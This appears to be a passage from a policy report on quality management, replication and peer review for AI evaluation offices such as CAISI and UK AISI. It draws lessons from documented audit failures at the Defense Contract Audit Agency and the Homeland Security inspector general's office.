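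Some of this has an innocent explanation. American companies share unreleased models in confidence, and publishing a weakness before they fix it could help attackers. But that doesn't explain why the centre couldn't publish a similar report on an American model after its release, when anyone can pay to use it.

The mandate creates a risk of bias, even though the 2026 measurements look mostly sound. CAISI could reduce it by deciding in advance which models get a public report, such as every model from any country that scores above a set ability level. American and Chinese models would then take the same tests and be reported in the same format. Politicians could still comment on the results, but they would have less control over which results the public saw.

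### Joint tests as replication

The British and American offices have tested models together since 2024, beginning with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. These tests were mainly a way of sharing the work. For the Claude model, the two offices ran separate, complementary tests. Together, the tests covered more than either office could have alone, but they did little to show whether a second laboratory would get the same score.

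*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a larger exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed NAAIMES, which covered two open-weight models in ten languages. The members wrote 6,000 new translated prompts, ran more than 130,000 cyber security prompts and set 40 agent tasks. This helps to show whether a test still works in another language, but that is different from repeating the same measurement.

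*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports combined results, so readers can't see whether the two offices agreed. Because the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, the offices gave it a wider interval. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. It completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and that gap is much better evidence of its relative weakness than its one full completion is of its ability.

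The report on Kimi K3 contains an accidental replication. It gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing. CAISI's report earlier that month gave the same model 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. If the 24% score has a similar standard error, the 2.6-point gap is about as large as chance usually produces.

The published error is probably too small, though. It is about what the simple formula gives for 2,000 unrelated results, but ExploitBench has only 41 software flaws. CAISI awards up to 16 points per flaw, for steps ranging from crashing the program to taking control of it. A model that fails an early step will usually fail the later ones too, so the points are closely related and the true error is larger. The two scores may therefore agree quite well.

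UK AISI's own estimate of the gap between open and closed models is better support for CAISI. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro hack about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking, which is within that range. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek is eight months behind covers five fields, so UK AISI's hacking estimate can't confirm or contradict it. The agreement on GLM-5.2 is more reassuring than agreement from a second American test would be, because UK AISI has no mandate to show that America is ahead.

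CAISI and UK AISI are not fully independent of each other, because CAISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, software that UK AISI created. An error in Inspect could affect both offices' results in the same way. To check for this, the offices could run the same model weights on the same tasks, each using its own software and without seeing the other's scores, and then publish both sets of results. They could do this with open-weight models without a developer's permission, starting with the 41 tasks they have already used.

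## Quality control inside the office, and two cases where it failed

An office has to catch most of its errors itself, before anyone acts on them, because a second laboratory might not repeat the test until months after the report comes out, if at all. Government auditors used to call the arrangements for catching these errors quality control. Two American audit offices had manuals, supervisors and internal checks for this purpose but still had to withdraw 93 reports between them. The 2024 Yellow Book replaced quality control with quality management, which starts by identifying what could go wrong in a particular office.

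### From quality control to quality management

Under the 2018 edition, an office wrote policies and procedures on a list of subjects and told its staff to follow them. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2025), a set of answers to auditors' questions, says that staff did not necessarily understand why some of those policies existed.

An office now starts with objectives, which are the results it wants. The Yellow Book sets objectives in six areas: leadership, independence and ethics, which work to accept, how to carry it out, resources, and communication. The office then looks for quality risks, which are those with a reasonable possibility of happening and of keeping it from an objective. It must design a response to each quality risk, meaning a policy or procedure that addresses it, and can't choose to accept the risk instead. It may drop any old policy that addresses no risk.

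Suppose an AI evaluation office wants every score in its reports to be correct. The program that marks a model's answers could be faulty, so the office has a second engineer mark 50 answers by hand. Some months later, a colleague from another team inspects five finished evaluations and finds that in two of them the second engineer signed the form without marking anything. The office could remind everyone to follow the procedure, but the 2024 rules also require it to ask why the second engineer skipped the check. It may learn that the check always falls on the day the report is due. It then moves the check to the first week and inspects again to see whether that worked. If it didn't, the office has to try something else.

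A named senior official is responsible for the office's quality control system and must evaluate it at least once a year. GAO allows three conclusions: the system gives reasonable assurance of good work, it does so except for faults that are severe but confined to part of it, or it does not. After the third conclusion, and until it fixes the problem, the office must qualify the statement in its reports that it followed the standards. The official can't just adopt the findings of an outside peer review, which covers a period that has already ended.

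The usual deadlines are 15 December 2025 for designing the system and 15 December 2026 for first evaluating it, but federal offices got more time because of the government shutdown in autumn 2025. Dalkin, Bingham and Gardner (2026) explained in *Professional Standards Update No. 99* that these offices could delay the design until 16 March 2026 and should evaluate the system within a year of starting it. An office that took the full extension has until March 2027 to finish its first evaluation, so there is hardly any evidence yet on whether the new approach works better than the old one.

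A quality risk assessment could easily turn into paperwork. CIGIE's *Toolkit for Implementing Quality Management Risk Assessments, 2024 Government Auditing Standards* (2025), which drew on staff from more than 35 inspectors general's offices, offers sample risks and responses. Many of the risks are simply an objective with "not" added, such as that leadership "is not responsible and accountable for quality". The toolkit presents these as a starting point, and GAO warns against copying and pasting from such aids. An AI office would learn very little from a risk worded that way, and more from asking what happens if a developer brings its release forward by a week when testing is half finished.

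### A review before the report goes out

An office can also have someone outside the team examine an evaluation before release. GAO's *Engagement Quality Reviews* gives the rules for this. The reviewer looks at the team's most important judgments, such as its choice of criteria, its use of specialists and its view that the evidence is sufficient, then reads the draft report and a selection of the underlying records to check whether the records support the conclusions. The director can't release the report until the reviewer confirms the review is complete. If the two can't agree, the reviewer tells other officials in the office that the review can't be completed.

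An office must decide whether it needs these reviews, and it may decide that it doesn't. GAO suggests them for performance audits that are highly technical, contentious or high-risk, and a test of whether an unreleased model can break into computers is all three.

Many audit offices use a narrower check called referencing, in which an experienced auditor who took no part in the work traces each fact and figure in the report back to the evidence. Referencing would catch a score copied wrongly from a log, but it is less likely to catch a poor choice of test tasks, because every number in the report could still be right.

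The reviewer has to be outside the team but can work for the same office and the same boss. This protects well against honest mistakes, but much less well when the boss wants a particular answer. The Yellow Book lets an office bring in a qualified outsider, which would help with this weakness and with a small office's shortage of uninvolved experts.

### The Defense Contract Audit Agency

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) checks what military contractors charge the Pentagon. In fiscal 2008 it had about 3,600 auditors and covered roughly 10,000 contractors. Among other things, it gave opinions on whether a contractor's accounting, billing and price-estimating systems were adequate. If the DCAA found a billing system adequate, the contractor could send invoices straight to the paying office without prior review, and auditors would do less testing there for several years.

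Auditors at two of the agency's offices in California complained to GAO that their supervisors were issuing opinions the evidence didn't support. GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2008) examined 14 audits from those offices. The working papers, the auditors' record of what they had tested and found, did not adequately support the final opinion in any of the 14.

One audit examined how one of the country's five largest contractors estimated its prices. The agency's senior auditor at the site had agreed in advance which estimates his staff would examine. He had also agreed to base the opinion on the final versions, after the auditors had reviewed drafts several times and told the contractor how to correct them. Even with this help, the contractor couldn't produce estimates that met the rules, and the auditors drafted an opinion of "inadequate in part". After the contractor objected, the senior auditor replaced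 the supervisor and threatened another auditor with disciplinary action unless he changed the draft, and the agency published an opinion of "adequate".

Another draft found six significant deficiencies in a billing system. One had let the contractor overcharge by $246,000, and another might have led to $3.5 million in overcharges. Managers replaced the auditor and the supervisor, and their successors changed the opinion from "inadequate" to "adequate". The agency later concluded that the $3.5 million finding rested on a flawed procedure. The managers may have been right to doubt that finding, but they should have ordered more testing. The new team dropped the findings without testing enough to show that the system was sound.

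A third office rushed its audits. Supervisors gave trainees complex audits of price proposals as their first assignments and generally didn't read the final working papers until after the reports had gone out. One supervisor told GAO that procurement officials sometimes asked for a report in as few as 20 days, based on whatever information the auditors had by then, and didn't want it to mention what was missing. Two supervisors signed 62 such reports, which supported more than $6.4 billion in contract negotiations.

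GAO had chosen these audits because people had complained about them, so they could have been unusual. GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2009) examined 69 assignments from seven offices across all five of the agency's regions, and found serious deficiencies in 65 and lesser ones in the other four. This sample wasn't random either, since GAO picked the offices because they gave mostly favourable opinions. The result doesn't prove that 94% of the agency's work was seriously deficient, but it does show that the trouble wasn't confined to California.

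Of the 69 assignments, 37 were audits of contractors' internal systems, and 33 of those lacked enough testing to support their opinions. Auditors had often checked only two, three or five transactions. A federal audit manual set a minimum of 45 for this sort of test. The larger sample matters because, if one transaction in 20 is faulty, a random sample of three will miss every faulty one about 86% of the time (0.95³), while a sample of 45 will do so only about 10% of the time. An AI office has much the same problem if it tries three attacks on a safeguard and reports that the safeguard held.

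Other auditors had lost their independence. In one case, auditors helped a contractor write new billing procedures, then returned and found the procedures adequate. In another, an auditor skipped some tests because "the contractor would not appreciate it". An auditor at a contractor already under investigation for fraud asked for more hours and drafted an opinion of "inadequate". His managers overruled him, and the agency marked down his performance appraisal for testing too much and going over budget.

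### Why the agency's own reviewers didn't stop it

DCAA measured itself mainly by output: cost per audit hour, dollars audited per hour, and whether it finished price audits within 30 days. It completed more than 30,000 assignments a year, or over eight for each auditor. Several managers told GAO they feared the government would hand the work to private firms, so they wanted to show high output at low cost. Auditors at all three offices in the 2008 investigation said limited hours had directly reduced their testing.

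A rule about signatures probably made this worse. A supervisor could sign a report with an "adequate" opinion if the branch manager had delegated that authority, but only a more senior manager could sign anything less favourable. A busy supervisor could therefore finish a favourable report sooner. In February 2008 the agency began requiring the more senior manager's signature on all reports of this type.

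DCAA also had internal reviewers, who found many of the faults. GAO studied the review files of 14 offices from fiscal 2004 to 2006. DCAA had rated 13 of the offices satisfactory, although its reviewers had recorded at least two serious breaches of the standards at ten of them. In the next two years it failed one of 40 offices. Reviewers could conclude that an audit had "demonstrated professional judgment" and then set aside its particular failings. Headquarters followed up only at the office that failed. The Defense Department's inspector general, who peer-reviewed the agency, had the same results and still gave DCAA a clean opinion.

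Auditors found eight significant deficiencies at a contractor working in Iraq. Without new evidence, supervisors dropped five and downgraded the other three to suggestions. One supervisor also told the lead auditor to copy a former supervisor's signature onto new papers. The agency later made the supervisor who gave that instruction its quality assurance manager for the western region, responsible for checking thousands of audits.

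The 2024 rules would have made some of this harder to ignore, because they require an office to ask how widespread a fault is and what caused it. The same breaches at ten of 14 offices would have needed an explanation. But the agency's reviewers already knew about the breaches, and a new form would have made little difference if the same managers had filled it in and still wanted the same number of audits.

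### How the agency answered, and what reform achieved

DCAA replied in July 2008 that the cases were a very small part of its offices' work and that it did not agree with the "totality" of GAO's conclusions. It admitted gaps in the working papers but had no evidence that supervisors had "willfully" removed findings. It also rejected GAO's conclusion that managers had intimidated staff and created an abusive workplace, because GAO had given no specifics. GAO had withheld names and incidents because the auditors feared retaliation.

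The evidence on that last point is mixed. *IG finds scattered workforce issues at Defense audit agency* (Government Executive, 2009) reports that the Defense Department's inspector general interviewed 68 employees and found only scattered problems, such as managers who raised their voices and unpaid overtime. The inspector general warned that the sample was too small to show how widespread the problems were. GAO had heard of reassignments and threats of discipline at two offices, some of them against auditors who had spoken to investigators. Both accounts could be true, because a manager can intimidate staff in one office without most of the agency noticing.

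The agency largely accepted the criticism of its audits' quality. It withdrew 80 reports, which had affected the planning of hundreds of other audits. The Pentagon's finance chief set up an oversight committee, and DCAA changed its performance measures and promised to follow up its reviewers' findings at every office. GAO thought these steps were positive but said in September 2009 that the agency's mission and strategic plan still put production first. GAO suggested that Congress give DCAA some of the legal protections that inspectors general have. Neither of GAO's reports shows how much money the bad audits cost, because GAO didn't redo them.

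Better audits also took longer. GAO reported in 2012 that about 25,000 of contractors' annual cost claims were waiting for an audit. The backlog had several causes, including years of rising contract spending, but more testing on each audit also meant fewer finished audits. Congress later temporarily barred the agency from auditing for civilian departments so that it would work through its Pentagon cases. An AI office that tests more thoroughly will also have to hire more staff, do fewer evaluations or let a queue build up, and developers won't wait for delayed evaluations.

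The agency now has a new quality management system. DCAA's *2024 Generally Accepted Government Auditing Standards (GAGAS) Update* (2025) announced a pilot by early October 2025 and full use by 15 December. That schedule meets the deadline, but the new system does not yet show whether supervisors have stopped dropping findings.

### Thirteen withdrawn reports on disaster response

In the Homeland Security inspector general's office, the pressure came from inside. After floods and hurricanes, the office sent teams of auditors to watch the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) at work and catch problems early. Many of their reports were full of praise. In 2017 the office withdrew a report on FEMA's response to the 2016 floods in Louisiana, and in 2018 it withdrew twelve more. It said the reports might not have answered the questions they were meant to answer, and some might have lacked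 enough evidence for their conclusions.

An internal review that the office published in May 2019 traced the favourable reports to John Kelly, who had run the emergency management audits and had since become acting inspector general. Kelly wanted what he called "feel good" reports. He praised FEMA to the auditors before they did their work, told them they would see it at its best, and had negative findings removed. He retired in June 2019.

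The auditors knew what sort of report their chief wanted before they had any evidence, so no one had to bribe or threaten them to get it. Auditing standards already required an open mind, sufficient evidence and a supervisor's review. These controls should have stopped the reports, but all thirteen got through. The reviewers worked for managers who wanted favourable reports, so they had little reason to ask whether the praise was justified.

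The office's problems continued after it withdrew the reports. In June 2021, GAO found that the office had worked without a strategic plan for four of the previous six years and still had no organisation-wide quality assurance programme. Its work had also become very slow. More than half of the projects it finished in fiscal 2020 had taken over 18 months. GAO attributed much of this to frequent changes of leadership and priorities, and made 21 recommendations.

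By then the inspector general was Joseph Cuffari, who took office in July 2019. In 2022 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published internal documents about a draft report on Homeland Security officers who had committed domestic abuse. Cuffari's office had removed passages on how lightly the department had disciplined some of them. He had objected that the draft second-guessed disciplinary decisions without the full facts. Missing facts would have been a good reason to send the auditors back for more, but not to leave readers unaware of the question. In 2024 an integrity panel of the inspectors general's council found that Cuffari had committed misconduct, including misleading senators during his nomination. He disputed the finding. It doesn't directly concern any report, but the Yellow Book's quality objectives include leaders' conduct because staff take their standards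 from it.

### Independence, competence and supervision in the two cases

An office has to know what kind of failure it has before it can choose a remedy, and the two cases differ.

| Failure | Defense contract auditors | Homeland Security inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Contractors influenced the scope and conclusions of audits, and auditors approved procedures they had helped to write | The head of the unit wanted favourable reports before the auditors had evidence |
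| Competence | Trainees handled complex price audits, and auditors tested far too few transactions | Less clear, since the weak evidence may reflect what managers asked for more than what the auditors could do |
| Supervision | Some supervisors didn't read the work before release, and others changed opinions without evidence | Supervisors let unsupported praise through, and the most senior of them had encouraged it |

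Training would have helped the Pentagon's trainees, but not the auditor whose managers punished him for testing too much, because he already knew how to do the job. Some of the testing was probably thin because managers allowed too few hours, even though it looks like incompetence. An AI office that finds a badly run evaluation should therefore check how much time the team had before sending anyone for training.

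A reviewer from outside the team might well have caught the three-transaction samples. The same reviewer would have had a much harder time at Homeland Security, because an objection would have gone up to the people who wanted the praise. Preventing that failure required a reviewer who didn't work for them, or a rule that kept the auditors' original findings on file for others to read.

### Risks for an AI office with a fixed release date

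The American framework's 30-day limit is close to the target DCAA had for its price audits. An AI office's risk table for a test that short could look like this.

| Quality risk | Response |
|---|---|
| The developer delivers the model late or brings the release forward | Rank the tests before work starts, and drop whole tests from the bottom of the list before cutting the number of trials in all of them |
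| A fault in the scoring program goes unnoticed | Run answers with known scores through it in the first week, and again after any change to the program |
| The developer sends a new version halfway through | Repeat a fixed core of tests on the new version, and don't combine results from the two |
| A manager softens a finding | Save the testers' draft, and require written evidence for any change to a conclusion |
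| The reviewer first sees the work on the last day | Have the reviewer check the plan, the first results and the draft at set dates |
| Managers reward teams for finishing on time | Judge teams partly on inspections of their completed work, and never mark anyone down for justified extra testing |
| A good result for one model leads to lighter testing of the next | Test every new model on the same core tasks, whatever its predecessor scored |

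The office has to adapt the table to each evaluation. For example, dropping whole tests works only if they measure different things. If the report must include both a hacking score and a biology score, the office may have to borrow staff or refuse part of the job.

The review schedule matters most when time is short. GAO notes that a reviewer can start before the draft is ready. In a 30-day test, the reviewer could approve the plan by day 3, look at the first scores and a few full logs around day 12, and get the draft on day 25. The reviewer would have settled any argument over the choice of tasks before then, while the team still had time to change them. The office would have to keep the reviewer free for the last five days, which is hard if it has only 30 or so staff.

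Sometimes the reviewer will still object on day 30. An office that uses the Yellow Book's version of this review can't release the report, though the developer can release the model. If the reviewer disputes only one conclusion, the team can remove it, say in the report that the question is unresolved, and let the reviewer finish reviewing the rest. If the dispute is over whether the scoring worked, none of the report's findings are safe to use, and the office should say that it has no result. DCAA's auditors gave in to officials who wanted the report on time and with no mention of what was missing, and the government then negotiated prices without knowing what its auditors hadn't checked.

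The hardest problem in the table to control is a manager who softens a finding, because that manager may also be the senior official who evaluates the quality system. In a small office, the same person could direct the test, edit the report and conclude at the end of the year that the system works. The Yellow Book allows such self-monitoring but warns that it is less likely to catch breaches. GAO suggests that small offices of similar size could monitor each other. The American and British offices already test models together, so each could inspect a few of the other's finished evaluations every year, comparing the testers' drafts with the published conclusions. Classified work would need separate inspectors with clearance.

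## Peer review of the office by outsiders

AI testing offices can choose whether to let another office inspect their finished work, but government audit offices that follow the Yellow Book must have outsiders examine their quality system and a sample of their work at least once every three years. This is called peer review. Its value depends on whether the reviewers examine the right files and are willing to draw an unwelcome conclusion. In 2007, for example, the Pentagon's inspector general saw a lot of bad work at the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) and still gave it a favourable opinion.

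### How a peer review works

GAO sets out the peer review procedure in paragraphs 5.155 to 5.190 of the 2024 text. Offices in a recognised programme, such as the one CIGIE runs for inspectors general, also follow that programme's rules.

1. The reviewers and the office sign a written agreement on the scope of the review. The reviewers must be independent of the office, its staff and the audits they will read. Between them they must know government auditing and how to conduct a peer review.
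2. The reviewers work out where bad audits are most likely. Warning signs include a new type of audit, inexperienced staff, a long relationship with the body under audit, political sensitivity and a tight budget. They use this assessment to choose a cross section of the office's work.
3. They read the chosen reports and the records behind them, check files on independence and training, and interview staff at different levels. They may also look at audits the office abandoned, since outside pressure could be the reason. For an AI office, that would include a test that ended when the developer withdrew access.
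4. They decide how serious each problem is, alone and together with the others, and give a rating.
5. If the rating is anything less than a pass, the office must reply in writing and describe what it has fixed or when it will.

The rating depends on which of four levels of severity a problem reaches. Suppose reviewers see no record that anyone checked the scoring program for an AI evaluation. That is an observed matter, which only means it deserves a closer look. It becomes a finding if it creates more than a remote possibility that the office's work won't meet the standards. If several evaluations lack the check because nobody is responsible for it, the office may have no reasonable assurance of good work in an important respect, and the finding becomes a deficiency. It becomes a significant deficiency if the reviewers conclude that the office's system as a whole can't give that assurance.

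An office with no deficiencies passes, even if it has some findings. An office with one or more deficiencies is rated "pass with deficiencies", or "fail" if a deficiency is significant. An office that reports externally must publish the peer review report, normally on a website, while an internal audit office gives it to the people who oversee its management. Reviewers sometimes put lesser findings in a separate letter, which the office can keep private.

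The rating scale is unchanged from GAO's *External Peer Review* (2018), but reviewers now judge whether the office has a working system of quality management. GAO says an office that never set one up could get either of the lower ratings. During the changeover, reviewers judge each audit by the rules that applied to it at the time. One review may therefore need both the 2020 and 2026 guides, according to CIGIE's *Update of the Guide for Conducting Peer Reviews of Audit Organizations* (2026).

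Inspectors general also use peer review outside formal audits. In its *External Peer Review Final Report* (2026), the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM OIG) assessed the Peace Corps inspector general's evaluation unit against the Blue Book and gave it a pass. An AI office could have a similar review without first becoming an audit office.

### Refereeing, replication and accreditation

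Scientists use "peer review" differently, to mean the refereeing of a paper before a journal publishes it. Repeating an experiment and accrediting a laboratory are also outside checks, and each catches different errors.

| Check | What the checker examines | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit peer review | The office's rules, records and staff, and a sample of finished work | A manager changed a conclusion without evidence | A careful team got a wrong score by an accepted method |
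| Refereeing a paper | The manuscript the authors submitted | The conclusion doesn't follow from the results | The authors left out an awkward result |
| Repeating an experiment | The model, in a new test | The original score was a fluke or came from faulty software | The office measured correctly but buried the result |
| Accrediting a laboratory | Whether the laboratory can carry out particular methods properly | Nobody validated the method or estimated its uncertainty | A manager misdescribed a valid measurement |

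Suppose testers get past a model's filter in 9 of 50 attempts, and their manager changes the draft's description of the filter from "weak" to "adequate". A second laboratory that repeats the test will also get past the filter about 9 times, and a referee of the report will see only the final wording. A peer reviewer of the office who compares the draft with the published report can find the change and ask for the evidence behind it.

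Now suppose that nobody altered the draft, but the testers used attacks that were a year out of date. Their records might be perfect, and the peer reviewer might have no complaint. A laboratory that repeated the test with newer attacks would be much more likely to discover that the filter was weaker than reported. Joint tests by the American and British institutes are therefore a useful addition to peer review, but they can't replace it.

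### The favourable opinion on the contract audit agency

On 1 May 2007, the Pentagon's inspector general rated the DCAA's quality control "adequate" for the year to September 2006. In *Defense Contract Audit Agency*, his Senate testimony as inspector general, Heddell (2009) explained that the reviewers had found ten deficiencies and made 20 recommendations, but decided that the deficiencies together were not significant enough to affect the whole system. Less than 15 months after the rating, GAO published the first of its two reports on the agency's unsupported audits.

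GAO found that the inspector general's conclusion was inconsistent with the detailed evidence in the same report. The reviewers had found serious breaches of the standards throughout the audits they read, but they drew the wrong overall conclusion from them. A larger sample would probably have made little difference. Some of the breaches were similar to ones the inspector general had already recorded in December 2003.

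The current rating system would make that mistake harder, because even one deficiency rules out a plain pass. But reviewers who want to avoid a bad rating can still classify a problem as a finding rather than a deficiency. The definitions of a deficiency and a significant deficiency both depend on judgment, and the ten "deficiencies" of 2007 might not all meet today's definition.

In August 2009, Heddell declared that the 2007 opinion would expire on the 26th of that month, a step he called an "extraordinary action." He recommended that the DCAA state in its audits that it no longer met the standard on quality control. According to the agency's testimony, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, every audit report it issued after the notice mentioned the expired review.

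The agency then asked GAO to delay the next peer review by at least two years so that it could finish its reforms. Heddell doubted that this was the right strategy. The delay lasted longer than two years. Government Executive's *Pentagon’s Internal Feud Over Contract Auditing Takes a New Twist* (March 2013) reported that the agency still had no opinion on its quality control. The inspector general reviewed the system as it stood in June 2013 and rated it "pass with deficiency", according to DCAA's *External Peer Review*. That rating came out in August 2014, so the Pentagon's largest audit agency had kept auditing for almost five years without a valid peer review, although losing the opinion had warned readers.

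### A change of reviewer

The Section 809 Panel, which advised Congress on defence purchasing, argued in its *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018) that the Pentagon's inspector general was the wrong reviewer for the Defense Contract Audit Agency. The panel pointed out that the inspector general's staff didn't do contract audits and so lacked the relevant expertise. The inspector general also supervised the agency's work and set policy for contract audits, which the panel considered incompatible with an independent review.

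Congress had already decided to bring in a private reviewer. Since October 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* has let the DCAA issue unqualified findings on contractors' annual cost claims only if a commercial auditor has reviewed the agency and passed it. The rating therefore matters far more than it did in 2009, and the agency has a strong reason to want a lenient reviewer.

The Defense Contract Audit Agency's (DCAA) peer review ratings improved when the reviewer changed. In March 2021, the Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG) gave the agency another "pass with deficiencies". *DoD IG has two opposing views on DCAA*, a post by Redstone GCI, a firm that advises contractors, cites 33 findings in 25 of the 60 audits reviewed. In *Peer Review Results* (2021), DCAA disputed some of the findings but promised training on the problems. Williams (2022), reviewing the agency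 for a private firm, Acuity Consulting, then gave it a clean pass in *Peer Review of the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA)*. DCAA (2025) reports that it passed again in 2025, with no letter of lesser findings.

The agency may have improved, or Acuity may have been easier to satisfy. Acuity's review was fairly thorough. Over about six months, its staff examined 69 of the agency's 2,713 audits and 22 of its 289 internal inspections, and interviewed 73 people. The audits came from the year that began in October 2020, and the agency was still developing its new training in March 2021, so better training can explain only part of the change. The government's representative in managing Acuity's contract was also a DCAA regional manager, so the agency under review helped to oversee its reviewer.

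None of this proves that Acuity was too lenient. A good way to find out would be to have both reviewers rate the same 20 audits without seeing each other's ratings. An AI office that changes its reviewer could do the same with a few evaluations.

Even when an office deserves to pass its peer review, the pass is only weak evidence that any particular report is sound. Private firms need a passing peer review before they can audit cost claims for the Pentagon. Yet DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Incurred Cost Audits Performed by Non‑Federal Auditors* (2025) found that 11 of 16 such audits had not complied with the standards. The inspector general had picked audits that looked risky, so the overall rate of noncompliance is probably lower. The DCAA disagreed with the resulting recommendations, and GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2025) reported the dispute without assessing who was right.

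### How often offices pass, and whether they go easy on each other

CIGIE's *IG Peer Reviews* lists the schedules, guides and checklists for reviews of inspectors general, but no tally of ratings. Individual results are public. For example, GAO OIG's *Peer Review Reports* shows that the Government Publishing Office's inspector general gave GAO's inspector general a pass rating in 2024. An older CIGIE survey notes that inspectors general must include peer review results in their semiannual reports to Congress, so CIGIE could tally the ratings from those reports.

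The closest available figures are for private accountants. *The latest from peer review*, published by the Minnesota accountants' society (MNCPA), covers reviews of individual jobs, not of an office's whole system. Over the three years to August 2024, 172 of 202 reviews (85%) ended in a pass and five in a fail. A similar pass rate among inspectors general would be hard to interpret, because either good offices or lenient reviewers would produce it.

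There seems to be little direct research on whether audit offices that review each other are lenient. They have a clear incentive to be, since an office that fails another this year may be reviewed by that office's staff next year. The Institute of Internal Auditors' guidance, *How do peer reviews fit into the QA process?*, treats a swap between two organisations as a failure of independence and requires a pool of at least three. CIGIE's audit committee assigns the reviewers and records who did the previous review, so an inspector general can't choose a friendly reviewer.

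Inspectors general have a poor record of policing misconduct by their peers. GAO examined five investigations that CIGIE's integrity committee completed between October 2020 and March 2025. The law allows 150 days for each, but the shortest took 427 days and the longest 1,246. These delays occurred in misconduct investigations, and they don't show that anyone wanted to protect a colleague.

There is also some evidence that peer review can identify bad auditors. Casterella, Jensen and Knechel reported in 2009 that American accounting firms were more likely to face malpractice claims if their peer reviews had found more weaknesses. So at least in private accounting, reviewers were strict enough for their findings to be informative. But those firms could lose clients or be sued, so they had reasons to take a review seriously that a government office may not have.

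### Choosing which evaluations to examine

A small office presents reviewers with a sampling problem. Suppose an AI office has completed 40 evaluations, four of them are seriously flawed, and the reviewers examine five at random. The chance that they miss all four is:

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 ≈ 0.57

Suppose four of an office's 40 evaluations are flawed, and outside reviewers examine five chosen at random. They will miss all four about 57% of the time, even if they recognise every flawed evaluation they open. To get that chance below 10%, they would have to examine 17 of the 40.

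Choosing which evaluations to examine by risk can help a great deal. Suppose the reviewers mark ten of 40 evaluations as risky, perhaps because the office had less than two weeks to do the work, used a new kind of test or had recently hired someone from the developer. The reviewers could then examine four of these ten and one of the other 30, choosing at random within each group.

| Where the four flawed evaluations are | Chance of missing all four: five chosen at random | Chance of missing all four: chosen by risk |
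|---|---|---|
| Three among the risky ten, one among the rest | 57% | 16% |
| One among the risky ten, three among the rest | 57% | 54% |
| All four among the rest | 57% | 87% |

Checking five evaluations finds flaws about as well as checking 14 chosen at random if the reviewers correctly judge where the flaws are, but much worse than random selection if they are badly wrong. Reviewers should therefore assess the risks themselves rather than rely on the office's managers, who may not know where the flaws are or may prefer that nobody looks there. They also need a complete list of evaluations to choose from, including abandoned tests and those whose results the office gave only in private briefings.

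A risk-based sample can't show how common flaws are in the office's work as a whole, because the reviewers chose evaluations they thought likely to have problems. If they find a flawed evaluation, they should examine more before deciding whether the fault lies with one team or the office's system.

The number of audits or evaluations reviewed matters more than the percentage. Acuity reviewed only about 2.5% of the DCAA's audits, but if a tenth of the agency's audits had been seriously flawed, a random sample of 69 would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of missing them all. Reviewing five of an AI office's 40 evaluations would cover 12.5% of them but give far weaker assurance. A small AI office should probably let reviewers see a quarter or a third of its work.

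### Who could review an AI evaluation office

Each candidate would have to understand how to test models, be independent of the office and be able to see its secrets.

| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign testing institute | Strong on models, with less experience of auditing | Outside the government, but may want to protect a partnership | Poor for classified work |
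| GAO | Strong on auditing, but would need specialists in testing models | Strong, because it works for Congress | Good for most work, with possible disputes over intelligence material |
| Inspector general | Strong on auditing, but would need the same specialists | Moderate, because the president can dismiss most of those in large departments | Good, subject to clearances |
| Scientific panel | Strong on methods | Depends on who appoints it and whether it advises the office | Depends on members' clearances |
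| Cleared academics | Strong on methods, with little experience of auditing | Varies, since some depend on developers for money or computing power | Good within the limits of each clearance |

UK AISI and its American counterpart have the best skills for reviewing each other, but the Institute of Internal Auditors rejects arrangements in which two organizations review only each other. UK AISI would also sometimes be reviewing tests run on Inspect, its own software. A ring of three or more institutes would avoid reciprocal reviews. For example, Britain could review America, America could review Canada, and Canada could review Britain. The reviewers would still depend on many of the same developers for access.

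The Section 809 Panel's objection would apply to the Commerce Department's own inspector general, who would be reluctant to find fault with the American centre's procedures after approving them in an earlier audit. An inspector general from another department would avoid this problem, but may have no staff to spare after the losses that the Partnership for Public Service found.

A scientific panel can have a similar conflict. Members of the EU's panel would be reviewing methods they had helped the AI Office design. A separate panel with no advisory role would be better suited. Academics who have never advised the office also avoid this conflict, but as individuals they lack an institution that can demand a missing file or check a year later whether the office has fixed the problems they found.

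A team led by GAO is probably the best choice for the United States. The Yellow Book requires reviewers to have the necessary knowledge collectively, so not everyone has to be an auditor or know how to test a model. GAO could supply the auditors, borrow testers from a foreign institute for unclassified evaluations, and use academics with security clearances for classified ones. It would check each outside specialist for ties to developers and keep control of the rating. The National Audit Office could lead a similar team in Britain, and the European Court of Auditors could lead one in the EU.

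This would cost more than a swap between friendly institutes, and GAO's auditors might defer too much to the borrowed specialists. To prevent that deference, GAO could ask two specialists to assess the same evaluation separately and explain any disagreement. The auditors could also notice that the office had ignored its own tester's objection without knowing which attack on a filter was best.

### Whether every three years is often enough

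Peer reviews can leave out whole years of an office's work. The Yellow Book requires a review every three years, but each one generally covers a single year. Acuity's review of the DCAA covered the year to September 2021, and the next review covered the year to September 2024, so audits from the two years in between were not eligible for selection in either.

Reviewing all three years closes that gap, but some of the work reviewed can be very old by the time the report comes out. DoD OIG's *External Peer Review of the Defense Contract Audit Agency System Review Report* (2021) covered the three years to June 2019 and came out in March 2021, more than four and a half years after that period began. An AI office that received a report that late might already have dropped most of the methods criticised in it.

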